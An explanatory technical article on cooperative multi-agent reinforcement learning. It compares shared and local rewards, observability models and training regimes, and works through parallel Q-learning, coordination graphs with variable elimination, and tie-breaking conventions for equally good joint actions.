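# Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning with a shared reward or with local rewards

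## The setting, the two reward arrangements and what agents can see

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and gradually shifts toward behavior that brings more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in one environment, and each agent's actions affect the others. The problem is cooperative when the designer wants all the agents to maximize one team objective. *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Su and Lu, 2024) lists traffic signal control, power dispatch, finance and robot control among the applications.

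The designer of a cooperative problem can give all agents a shared reward, which scores the team as a whole, or give each agent a local reward. With local rewards, the team objective is their sum or average. The difficulty of learning also depends on whether agents observe the full state of the environment or only part of it, and whether they observe everyone's actions or only their own.

### One agent

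The usual model for a single agent is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. For example, a router in a wireless sensor network passes data packets toward their destination. Its state is the set of packets it holds and the set of neighboring routers within radio range. It can forward a packet to one of those neighbors, acknowledge a packet it has received, or drop a packet. Its reward is 1 when it receives an acknowledgment and 0 otherwise.

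A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. It maps each state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The discount makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value. Some work uses a fixed number of steps or the long-run average reward per step instead.

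The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. $Q^*$ denotes the action values under the best possible policy. An agent that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally by picking the action with the largest $Q^*(s,a)$ in each state.

Q-learning does this from experience, without any prior knowledge of $P$ or $r$. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent works out a target $y$, the value that this one step of experience suggests, and moves its estimate part of the way toward it:

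$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b \in \mathcal{A}} Q(s', b), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q(s,a) + \alpha\, y.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the current estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 4, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The target is then $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 2.26. With finitely many states and actions, the estimates converge to $Q^*$ with probability 1, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that the learning rates shrink so that their sum diverges but the sum of their squares is finite. The proof also requires the environment's transition probabilities and rewards to stay the same while the agent learns, a condition that can fail when other agents in the environment are learning too.

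### Several agents and one objective

There are $N$ agents, and each agent $i$ has its own action set $\mathcal{A}_i$. The next state and the rewards depend on the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$, the list of all agents' actions at that step. Each agent has a local policy $\pi_i$, and together these make up the joint policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. If the local policies are random, the agents randomize independently, so $\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid s)$. The joint value, or joint Q-function, $Q^*(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the expected long-run reward of taking joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards.

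One can view such a team as one big agent whose action set is the product of the individual sets, as Parr (2024) does in *Multi-agent RL Cooperative Case*. This product quickly gets large. Ten routers with four options each have only forty individual options but $4^{10}$ joint actions in every state, which is more than a million. More agents do not always mean more joint actions, though. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* gives the counterexample of a system with 1,000 control variables of $k$ settings each, which has $k^{1000}$ joint actions whether a designer divides the variables among few agents or many. Parr's reservation about the one-big-agent view is that picking the best joint action requires perfect knowledge of the joint state, or full communication between the agents at every decision.

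The team objective is the expected long-run total of everyone's rewards. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, with $r_i$ for the reward of agent $i$, it is

$$J(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right].$$

Other surveys, including *Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2019) and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019), divide the inner sum by $N$ and maximize the average. For a team of fixed size, this rescales $J$ by a constant and doesn't change the ranking of joint policies. The difference matters when comparing returns across teams of different sizes.

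### Shared and local rewards

Under a shared reward, all the reward functions are identical:

$$r_1(s,\mathbf{a}) = r_2(s,\mathbf{a}) = \cdots = r_N(s,\mathbf{a}) = r(s,\mathbf{a}).$$

Under local rewards, each $r_i(s,\mathbf{a})$ can be a different function, agent $i$ receives only its own, and the team reward is $\bar{r} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i$. The shared reward is a special case: if all the $r_i$ equal $r$, their average is $r$ again. (Their sum is $Nr$, which has the same best policies.)

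A local-reward problem can also be turned into a shared-reward problem with the same objective, by collecting all the local rewards at every step, averaging them and sending the average to every agent. The two arrangements therefore have the same best joint policy for the team, but differ in the reward signal each agent receives. Often nobody can collect the rewards centrally. Zhang and colleagues give cost, scalability and robustness as reasons why a central controller may be missing. Lee and colleagues add privacy, and give the example of robots that work in separate regions and earn rewards that depend on their location.

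Lee and colleagues' example, a sensor network, shows the difference. Suppose the network has six routers and four of them receive an acknowledgment at one step.

With a shared reward, every router receives 4, including the two whose packets went nowhere. A router that dropped a packet by mistake gets the same reward as the router that made the best decision, so it has to learn over many steps which part of the reward depends on its own behavior. Working out how much each agent's action contributed to a shared reward is called the credit assignment problem.

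With local rewards, four routers receive 1 and two receive 0. Each reward is now clearly connected to the router's own decision, but it leaves out how that decision affected the other routers. A router can earn its acknowledgment by sending packets to a neighbor that is already overloaded, and the resulting losses then reduce the rewards of other routers two hops further on. The team objective is still the long-run total of acknowledgments, but no single router receives a reward that measures it.

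An agent can also receive a local reward without having it as a goal. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) defines a team as agents with a common goal and no private goals. In the more general Markov game, or stochastic game, each agent has its own reward function and tries to maximize its own return. The standard solution to such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

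A Nash equilibrium can be bad for the team. Suppose two routers can each relay the other's packets, which lowers the relaying router's reward by 1 for battery use and raises the other's by 3. If both relay, each gets 2 and the team gets 4. But each router gets more by not relaying, 3 instead of 2 if the other relays and 0 instead of −1 if it doesn't. The only equilibrium is therefore for neither to relay, which gives a team total of 0. If both routers received the team total as a shared reward, each would do better by relaying, because that raises the total by 2 whatever the other does. With a shared reward, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, though there may be worse ones too. This matters when reading published guarantees because, according to Jiang and colleagues, the fully decentralized methods for separate rewards aim for a Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker target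 than the maximum of $J$.

Researchers use many names for the two arrangements. Lee and colleagues call a shared reward "centralized rewards" and local ones "decentralized rewards". Jiang and colleagues use "shared reward setting" and "reward sum setting". Zhang and colleagues distinguish a common reward from a team-average reward. They note that AI researchers call the common-reward model a multi-agent Markov decision process, while control and game theorists call it a Markov team. "Joint", "global", "central" and "team" reward usually mean the shared reward, and "individual" reward usually means the local one.

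### What the agents observe

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the distinction between independent learners and joint-action learners, which most later work has kept. An independent learner applies Q-learning to its own actions and ignores the other agents. Its experience after each round is a pair $\langle a_i, r \rangle$, its own action and the reward. A joint-action learner learns a value for every joint action $\mathbf{a}$ from experiences $\langle \mathbf{a}, r \rangle$, so it must observe what the others did. With two agents and two actions each, the independent learner keeps two values and the joint-action learner four. The joint-action learner must also estimate how its partner behaves, because the value of its own action depends on what the partner does at the same moment.

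Claus and Boutilier studied repeated games without states. Lee and colleagues apply the same terms to problems with states, and assume that both kinds of learner observe the full state. When an agent observes only part of the state, the standard model for a shared reward is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$ at each step. Because one observation may give little information about the true state, the agent's policy generally maps its whole history of observations and actions, $h_i$, to an action.

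Pynadath and Tambe classify "partly observable" settings by what the team's observations reveal about the state. Under individual observability, each agent's own observation determines the state. Under collective observability, it takes all the agents' observations together to determine it. For example, a network is collectively observable if the state is the list of all the routers' queues and each router knows its own queue. If the state also includes radio interference that no router can measure, even the pooled observations leave the state uncertain, which Pynadath and Tambe call collective partial observability. They also have a class for agents that receive no feedback. The multi-agent Markov decision process assumes individual observability. The Dec-POMDP allows for the general case, and its collectively observable version is called the Dec-MDP.

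The table combines the reward arrangement with what an agent observes.

| What an agent observes | Shared reward | Local rewards, with their sum or average as the team objective |
|---|---|---|
| Full state and all actions (joint-action learner) | Multi-agent Markov decision process, or Markov team | Markov game with team-average reward; "networked multi-agent MDP" if neighbors also exchange estimates |
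| Full state and own action only (independent learner) | Multi-agent Markov decision process with independent learners | Markov game with independent learners and a team objective |
| Own observations only | Dec-POMDP, or partially observable identical-payoff stochastic game | Partially observable stochastic game with a team objective |

In every row, the model on the left is a special case of the one on the right. The upper two rows have the same underlying models and differ only in the learner. If an agent observes the full state, seeing the others' actions matters only while it is learning the value of those actions, because its learned policy maps the state directly to its own action.

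The surveys also cover different parts of the table, which matters when comparing their conclusions. Lee and colleagues concentrate on local rewards with full information, in the upper right. The fully decentralized methods that Jiang and colleagues survey are mostly in the middle row. Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the cooperative problem by its shared reward and works mainly with the Dec-POMDP, in the lower left.

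### Training and acting

An agent may observe much less when it acts than was available while it learned. Amato therefore treats the agent and the learning algorithm as separate. An agent's policy takes states or observations as input, never rewards, so a trained team can run where nobody measures rewards. The learning algorithm needs rewards to tell better policies from worse ones, and it may also have access to much other information.

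Amato distinguishes three regimes:

- In centralized training and execution, a controller gathers the histories of all agents and chooses everyone's action.
- In centralized training with decentralized execution (often CTDE), each agent acts on its own history $h_i$, but the training algorithm has the observations and actions of all agents, and perhaps the true state from a simulator.
- In decentralized training and execution, the algorithm for agent $i$ has only that agent's history, action and observation, plus the shared reward.

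In the middle regime, as formalized in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent draws its action from $\pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$, while training may use a critic, a learned value estimate such as $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, that takes in the full state and every agent's action. The agents don't need the critic after training. This is by far the most popular of the three regimes, but it requires somewhere to train centrally. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) warns that the central infrastructure may be infeasible in fully distributed settings or where privacy is critical.

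So agents can be in one row of the table during training and another when they act. For example, routers that learn in a simulator can be in the top row during training and in the bottom row once they are installed.

In an arrangement between central training and complete isolation, agents communicate only with their neighbors over a network. Zhang and colleagues count this as one of three basic information structures, alongside the central controller and the fully decentralized case. The terminology is confusing because researchers use the same words differently. Zhang and colleagues call learning over a network decentralized, while Jiang and colleagues reserve "fully decentralized" for agents that get no information from each other at any time, and leave networked agents out of their survey. Amato prefers to call the networked methods "distributed". In the survey by Lee and colleagues,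 "decentralized" often describes the rewards.

### Where the models came from

The idea of a team whose members share a goal but not their information comes from economics. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory in the 1950s and 1960s, at first for a single decision in a static situation. Pynadath and Tambe start from a later version of the theory and add changes over time, noisy observations and explicit messages with a cost. Amato traces central training to the same tradition, in which one solves the problem for the whole team and then gives each member its part of the solution.

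Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in game theory in 1953, and Michael Littman proposed them as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning in 1994. Craig Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) described the multi-agent Markov decision process as a cooperative game in which all agents have the same utility function. Daniel Bernstein, Shlomo Zilberstein and Neil Immerman introduced the Dec-POMDP in 2000.

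### Two meanings of coordination

The word "coordination" in Boutilier's title has since caused some confusion. It can mean coordination during learning, where agents exchange information such as rewards, value estimates or policy parameters, or coordination in acting, where their separate choices fit together into one good joint action.

Lee and colleagues are referring to learning when they write that joint-action learners with a shared reward need no coordination to find the optimal policy, and that learning with local rewards is impossible without coordination. Boutilier is concerned with acting, and discusses conventions and learning methods that let agents who already have the same utility function settle on matching choices. Zhang and colleagues are also referring to acting when they caution that agents may all have learned the correct Q-function and still choose actions that don't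 fit together.

Suppose routers 1 and 2 each hold a packet, and relays C and D can each accept one packet per step. It is best if the routers use different relays, and it does not matter which router uses which. Both routers receive the shared reward and observe everything, so each can learn the value of all four joint actions without communicating. Even if both learn every value correctly, they can collide when they act, because router 1 may choose C expecting router 2 to take D, while router 2 chooses C expecting router 1 to take D. Agents with local rewards can have the opposite problem. They may have to exchange estimates throughout training to learn what the joint actions are worth to the team, but if one joint action is clearly the best, they do not need to agree on anything further when they act.

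## Learning joint values when agents share a reward and see everything

If agents share a reward and each sees the full state and everyone's actions, each agent has all the data that a central learner would have. It can therefore learn the joint values on its own, without exchanging rewards or estimates with the other agents.

### Q-learning in parallel

Viewed as a single agent, the team faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states as a proposition that the best value this agent can reach therefore equals the best value any joint policy of the team can reach, and that some deterministic joint policy reaches it.

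Now let every agent $i$ keep its own table $Q^i(s, \mathbf{a})$, with one entry for each state and joint action. At step $k$ the team is in state $s_k$, takes the joint action $\mathbf{a}_k$, receives the shared reward and arrives in $s_{k+1}$. In the scheme that Lee and colleagues describe, each agent then makes the update

$$Q^i_{k+1}(s_k,\mathbf{a}_k) = Q^i_k(s_k,\mathbf{a}_k) + \alpha_k\left[r(s_k,\mathbf{a}_k) + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{b}} Q^i_k(s_{k+1},\mathbf{b}) - Q^i_k(s_k,\mathbf{a}_k)\right].$$

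This is the single-agent rule with a joint action in place of an action. Nothing on the right-hand side comes from another agent's table. The argument that the agents end up with the best joint policy has four steps:

1. Every agent observes the same states, joint actions and rewards, so every agent runs Q-learning on the same Markov decision process.
2. Q-learning converges to the optimal action values with probability 1, so each table converges to optimal joint values. (With finitely many agents, the probability that all the tables converge is also 1.)
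3. The optimal values of a Markov decision process are unique, even where several policies are optimal, as Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, point out. All the tables therefore converge to the same function $Q^*$.
4. Each agent looks up the joint action with the largest value in the current state and plays its own component of it. If there is only one best joint action, the components fit together.

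Agents that start with the same initial values and use the same step sizes have identical tables after every update. They can explore independently, as long as they all update the entry for the joint action that occurred, because Q-learning estimates the value of acting optimally from the next step on, whatever rule picks the actions during training.

The environment still has to let each agent observe what the others did, and someone has to measure the team's result and send it to every agent. The scheme also duplicates work, since each of the $N$ agents computes the same table.

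### What each condition is for

| Condition | Where the argument uses it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | Steps 1 and 3 | The tables converge to different functions |
| Full state visible | Step 1 | One table entry mixes situations that have different values |
| All actions visible | Step 1 | An agent can't tell which entry to update |
| Every joint action tried in every state, infinitely often | Step 2 | Some entries may never become accurate |
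| Suitable step sizes | Step 2 | Estimates stop moving too early, or never settle |
| Bounded rewards and a finite look-up table | Step 2 | The convergence proof doesn't apply |
| One best joint action in each state | Step 4 | Agents may play parts of different best joint actions |

Watkins and Dayan proved step 2 for a single agent. They call infinitely many visits to each entry the most important condition, and argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with fewer, because rewards and transitions are random. The usual step-size condition applies to each entry separately. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that this condition already implies infinitely many visits, because the step sizes used at an entry can't have an infinite sum otherwise.

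A common way to keep visiting everything is ε-greedy exploration, where an agent takes its best-known action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a random one otherwise. With two actions each and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each agent picks any given action with probability at least 0.05, so two agents exploring independently produce any given joint action with probability at least 0.0025. This isn't enough if the environment has traps, such as the case in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) of a set of states that the learner can enter but never leave. Once inside, the learner visits everything outside only finitely often. Exploration may also decline over time. According to *Robbins-Monro conditions for persistent exploration learning strategies* (2018), learning still converges if every state keeps recurring and exploration declines slowly enough for the chosen step sizes.

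Shangtong Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved a version of step 2 in the proof-checking language Lean. The theorem applies to any finite action set, including joint actions. It assumes that a fixed policy picks the actions during learning, that this policy can lead from any state-action pair to any other without periodic cycling, and that the step size at time $t$ is $1/(t+2)^\nu$ with $\nu$ between 2/3 and 1. A team that acts uniformly at random throughout training can meet these conditions, but the theorem doesn't cover an ε-greedy team, because its policy changes along with its tables. That case still relies on the older pen-and-paper proofs.

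None of these results applies when a neural network replaces the table. Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may not converge correctly with representations other than a table, and Lee and colleagues describe guarantees for nonlinear approximation as elusive.

### Two tables in a small game

Suppose there is one state, and two agents each choose left (L) or right (R). The shared reward is 4 for (L, L), 2 for (R, R) and 0 otherwise. As the next state is always the same, future rewards add the same constant to the value of every joint action, so we can set $\gamma = 0$. With a step size of 0.5, each update moves an entry halfway to the reward. Agent 1 starts with 0 in every entry, and agent 2 starts with 3.

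| Joint action tried | Reward | Agent 1: LL, LR, RL, RR | Agent 2: LL, LR, RL, RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| (R, R) | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 2.5 |
| (L, L) | 4 | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 3.5, 3, 3, 2.5 |
| (L, R) | 0 | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 3.5, 1.5, 3, 2.5 |
| (R, L) | 0 | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 |
| (L, L) | 4 | 3, 0, 0, 1 | 3.75, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 |
| (R, R) | 2 | 3, 0, 0, 1.5 | 3.75, 1.5, 1.5, 2.25 |
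| (L, L) | 4 | 3.5, 0, 0, 1.5 | 3.875, 1.5, 1.5, 2.25 |

After the first update, agent 1 has its highest value at (R, R), which is the lowest entry in agent 2's table. This disagreement can lead to a bad choice at the next step, but it doesn't harm the learning, because both agents update the entry for the joint action they take. From the second update on, both have their highest value at (L, L). The gap between their estimates for (L, L) halves with every visit, from 3 to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, and the two tables approach the same limit of 4, 0, 0 and 2.

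A constant step size of 0.5 violates the condition on the sum of squares, but this is harmless here because the rewards have no noise. If (L, L) gave a reward of 0 or 8 with equal probability, the estimates would keep fluctuating around 4, and the agents would need shrinking step sizes for the estimates to converge.

### Why the argument fails for local rewards

Now suppose each agent in the same game receives a local reward. For (L, L), agent 1 receives 1 and agent 2 receives 3. For (R, R), agent 1 receives 2 and agent 2 receives 0. The totals are the same as before, but agent 1's table now converges to 1 for (L, L) and 2 for (R, R), while agent 2's converges to 3 and 0. So agent 1 plays R, agent 2 plays L, and the team gets 0.

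Both tables are correct for the reward that their owner receives. In general, the table of agent $i$ converges to the function that satisfies

$$Q_i^*(s,\mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_i(s,\mathbf{a}) + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{b}} Q_i^*(s',\mathbf{b})\right],$$

which is what the joint action would be worth to agent $i$ if the whole team acted for its benefit from the next step on. Each agent still runs a valid form of Q-learning that converges, but to a different function for each agent, so step 3 fails.

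Adding up the finished tables would solve this one-state game, since $1+3=4$ and $2+0=2$, but it doesn't work in general. Suppose joint action A gives no immediate reward and leads to a second state, where the team chooses which agent receives 10 and which receives 0, and the episode ends. Joint action B gives each agent 6 immediately and ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, both agents learn a value of 9 for A, because each agent's update takes the maximum of 10 and 0. These values add up to 18, which is more than the 12 for B. But only one agent can get the 10, so A is worth only 9 to the team and B is better. The error comes from maximizing separately for each agent before adding. Agents with local rewards therefore have to combine their information while they are learning rather than afterward.

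### How fast the table grows

With a shared reward, the main obstacle is the size of the table. Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions in every state. With only 1,000 states, one table has almost ten billion entries and takes 78 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry, and every agent needs its own copy. An eleventh agent makes each table five times as large. Zhang and colleagues call this the combinatorial nature of multi-agent reinforcement learning.

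The agents also have to fill the table. If they act uniformly at random, a given joint action comes up about once in ten million visits to a state. Under ε-greedy exploration with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a particular joint action in which no agent takes its greedy action has probability $0.02^{10}$, or about $10^{-17}$. The theorem still holds because this joint action would occur infinitely often in an infinite run, but no real training run would reach it.

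Finally, the agents have to maximize over joint actions, both to find the largest value in the next state for each update and to choose the best joint action for each decision. A neural network can replace the table and generalize to joint actions that the team hasn't tried, but without further structure the agents would still have to search through millions of joint actions. This often makes it impractical to treat the team as one big agent, even though doing so is correct.

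### Splitting the joint value into local terms

Most agents in a large team affect only a few others directly. Guestrin, Koller and Parr, in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (2001), use this to find the best joint action without listing them all. They write the joint value as a sum of terms that each depend on a few agents. In their four-agent example, leaving out the state,

$$Q(\mathbf{a}) = Q_1(a_1,a_2) + Q_2(a_2,a_4) + Q_3(a_1,a_3) + Q_4(a_3,a_4).$$

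The coordination graph of this function has a node for each agent and an edge between any two agents that appear in the same term. Here the graph is a loop through agents 1, 2, 4 and 3. With five actions per agent, the four terms need 100 numbers, compared with 625 for the full table.

To find the maximum, the agents use variable elimination, which deals with one agent at a time:

1. Agent 4 appears only in $Q_2$ and $Q_4$. For each of the 25 combinations of $a_2$ and $a_3$, it works out its best reply and the value of that reply, $e_4(a_2,a_3) = \max_{a_4}[Q_2(a_2,a_4) + Q_4(a_3,a_4)]$.
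2. Agent 3 does the same for each combination of $a_1$ and $a_2$, with $e_3(a_1,a_2) = \max_{a_3}[Q_3(a_1,a_3) + e_4(a_2,a_3)]$.
3. Agent 2 computes $e_2(a_1) = \max_{a_2}[Q_1(a_1,a_2) + e_3(a_1,a_2)]$.
4. Agent 1 chooses the action that maximizes $e_2(a_1)$. The others then look up their replies in reverse order: agent 2, agent 3, agent 4.

This gives the exact maximum in $125+125+25+5 = 280$ evaluations instead of 625. The saving is far greater for larger teams. For a chain in which each agent has five actions and interacts only with its neighbors, Garrido-Merchán counts 25 operations per link. Ten agents therefore need 225 operations, compared with almost ten million joint actions.

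The computation grows exponentially with the induced width of the graph, which is the largest number of other agents whose actions any one agent has to consider when its turn comes. The width is 1 on a chain and 2 in the loop above. If every agent interacts with every other, the width is $N-1$ and the graph does not reduce the computation.

### When the sum is accurate

Variable elimination finds the right joint action only if the joint value really is a sum of small terms, or close to one. Ding, Tang and Jing (2025), in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition under which a sum over pairs is exact: both the reward and the transition probabilities must be sums over the edges of the graph,

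$$r(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{(i,j)} r_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j), \qquad P(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{(i,j)} P_{ij}(s' \mid s,a_i,a_j).$$

Substituting these into $r + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a})\,V(s')$ gives a sum over edges for any state value $V$. The condition on rewards is often reasonable, but the one on transitions is much stricter. It holds, for example, if one randomly chosen pair of agents alone determines the next state at each step. But if many agents each change their own part of the state at the same time, the probability of a particular next state is usually a product of local probabilities, not a sum. The joint value may still split then, but only if $V$ has a suitable form.

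In some tasks, the reward can't be written as a sum of terms that each depend on two agents, as *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) proves with one-step games for three or more agents. A simple example is a reward of 1 if three agents all push and 0 otherwise. If we add a function's values for the joint actions in which an odd number of agents push and subtract its values for the rest, any term that depends on only two agents cancels out, because the third agent's choice flips the sign without changing the term. Any sum of pairwise terms therefore gives 0, but this reward gives 1. Terms that depend on all three agents would solve this, but they need larger tables.

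Guestrin and colleagues approximate the state value by a weighted sum of functions that each depend on a small part of the state. They assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities and rewards, and that each part of the next state depends on only a few parts of the current state and a few actions. The terms of the sum stay local when the agents look one step ahead, so the agents can maximize the approximate value exactly. Guestrin and colleagues find the weights with a linear program and say that there is in general no guarantee of how good the approximation is.

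They tested the method on networks of computers, where one agent per machine decides whether to reboot it and a dead machine makes its neighbors more likely to fail. With 30 machines there are more than $10^{28}$ states and about a billion joint actions. Running time grew linearly with the number of machines for a given type of network and set of functions. The resulting policies did better than two earlier methods in which agents share rewards or values, and came close to a loose upper bound on the best possible result. This is good evidence that the computation scales, but it isn't a fair test of learning, because the new method had the full model while the earlier ones learned from 10,000 iterations of experience.

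### Recent work on the reduction

Newer methods are designed to get similar savings while learning from experience. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a graph of how agents influence each other to derive an exact decomposition of the Q-function. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts from such a graph, and shares the learned parameters among agents so that the parameters can be reused in networks of other sizes.

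*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns one Q-function per region (a small group of agents) and combines these functions by passing messages instead of eliminating agents one by one. A region's message to an agent gives the best value the region can reach for each of that agent's actions. The agent's message back gives the value of those actions in its other regions. After a fixed number of rounds, each agent picks the action with the highest accumulated value. Garrido-Merchán notes that the corresponding max-plus algorithm is exact on graphs without loops and approximate on all others.

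Ding and colleagues avoid the joint maximization by improving one agent's policy at a time, but this alone can get stuck. In their three-agent example, everyone choosing action 1 is worth 1.2 and everyone choosing action 0 is worth 2, but no agent gains by switching from 1 to 0 alone. They let agents choose in a fixed order, with each seeing some of the earlier choices. If agent 2 responds to agent 1, and agent 3 to agent 2, then agent 1 can switch to 0 and the others will follow.

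They prove that agents can reach the global optimum without seeing every earlier choice. In the four-agent loop above, agent 4 needs to see only the choices of agents 2 and 3, the two that its best reply depends on in variable elimination. The proof assumes that the graph correctly describes the joint value, and the agents must be able to communicate their choices before everyone has acted.

In one-step games on stars, rings, trees and meshes, agents reached the optimum both with this sparse arrangement and when they could see every earlier choice, while agents who chose independently often got stuck. The benefit was marginal in a simulation of nine traffic signals, where each signal saw only its own intersection. On a hard map of the video game StarCraft II, where the authors had to make up the graph, the sparse arrangement improved the results of QMIX, a widely used value-decomposition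 method. Letting agents see every earlier choice worsened the results, possibly because the larger policies need more experience.

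## Picking the same joint action when several are equally good

Agents that share a reward and see everything can each learn the optimal joint values by running Q-learning in parallel, but they can still fail if several joint actions have the highest value. Craig Boutilier raised this objection in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*. Suppose two agents each choose left or right, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they don't:

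| | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1: right | 0 | 1 |

Both agents know this table. Agent 1 may play left, as its part of (left, left), while agent 2 plays right, as its part of (right, right). Each follows an optimal joint policy, but together they get 0. More training doesn't help, because both tables are already correct. (The same small table also defeats methods that write the joint value as a sum of one function per agent.)

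Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem. Both ways of matching are Nash equilibria, and the agents have no conflict of interest, since both give the same reward. In a third equilibrium, each agent flips a fair coin. Whatever one agent does, it matches the other half the time, so neither can gain by changing its policy alone, even though the team gets only 1/2 on average.

A central controller could play (left, left) half the time and (right, right) half the time, and always get 1. If two agents each flip their own coin, they play left and right just as often but match only half the time. Garrido-Merchán therefore cautions that although treating the team as one big agent gives the right optimal value, agents that act separately may be unable to reach it without a common tie-breaking rule or random seed.

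### How often random choices match

Suppose $N$ agents each pick one of two equally good conventions at random, and the team is rewarded only if all of them match. The first agent can pick either one, and each of the other $N-1$ agents then matches it with probability 1/2, so

$$P(\text{all match}) = 2^{-(N-1)}.$$

If each agent chooses independently and uniformly at random between two equally good conventions, the probability that all agents choose the same one is 1/2 for two agents, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten. With $N$ agents and $M$ equally good conventions, it is $M^{-(N-1)}$, or 1/81 for five agents and three conventions. The loss is smaller if a partial match has some value. For example, if ten agents stand in a line and earn 1 for each pair of neighbors that match, random choices between two conventions earn 4.5 out of 9 on average.

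It can also be much larger. *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* (Wang and Sandholm, 2002) gives an example with three agents and three actions each. The team gets 10 if all three choose the same action, 5 if all three choose different actions, and −20 if exactly two match. If the agents choose at random, these outcomes have probabilities 1/9, 2/9 and 2/3, so the team averages about −11.

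### A controller or messages

The most demanding remedy is a central controller, which picks one optimal joint action and sends each agent its part. It needs a working connection to every agent at every step.

Agents can also break ties by communicating. Agent 1 announces its action from an optimal joint action. If several optimal joint actions include that action, agent 2 announces its own next, and so on until only one joint action fits, which the agents then play. In the left/right table, a one-bit message is enough. The agents need messages only in states with ties, and they all know which states these are because they have the same table. But they have to wait for the messages before acting, and a lost message can cause a mismatch.

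### A fixed ordering

Boutilier's lexicographic convention needs no messages while the agents act. The designer gives every agent the same ordering of the agents and of each agent's actions. In each state, every agent then does the following:

1. It finds all joint actions with the highest value.
2. Among these, it keeps the ones in which agent 1's action comes earliest in the ordering.
3. It does the same for agent 2's action, then agent 3's, until one joint action is left.
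4. It plays its own part of that joint action.

In the left/right table, if left comes before right, both agents arrive at (left, left).

If the agents know the optimal joint values and follow this rule in every state, their joint policy is optimal. They all start with the same set of joint actions and apply the same rule, so they all arrive at the same joint action, $\mathbf{a}^*(s)$. This joint action has the highest value in its state, so the optimal state value $V^*$ satisfies

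$$V^*(s) = Q^*(s,\mathbf{a}^*(s)) = r(s,\mathbf{a}^*(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a}^*(s))\, V^*(s').$$

The value of the policy that always plays $\mathbf{a}^*(s)$ satisfies the same equation. With finitely many states and $\gamma < 1$, the equation has only one solution, so this policy achieves $V^*$.

The argument works for any rule that makes the agents choose the same optimal joint action in each state, so they never have to agree on a whole policy. For example, ten states with two optimal joint actions each allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ optimal joint policies, but the agents can agree on a joint action in each state separately and still end up with one of these policies.

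The rule requires all agents to label actions the same way. Two robots that face each other will fail to coordinate if each calls its own left "left". Large teams also can't list all their joint actions to find the ties. If the joint value splits into local terms, each agent can instead run variable elimination in the same order and with the same tie-breaking rule, so that they all get the same joint action.

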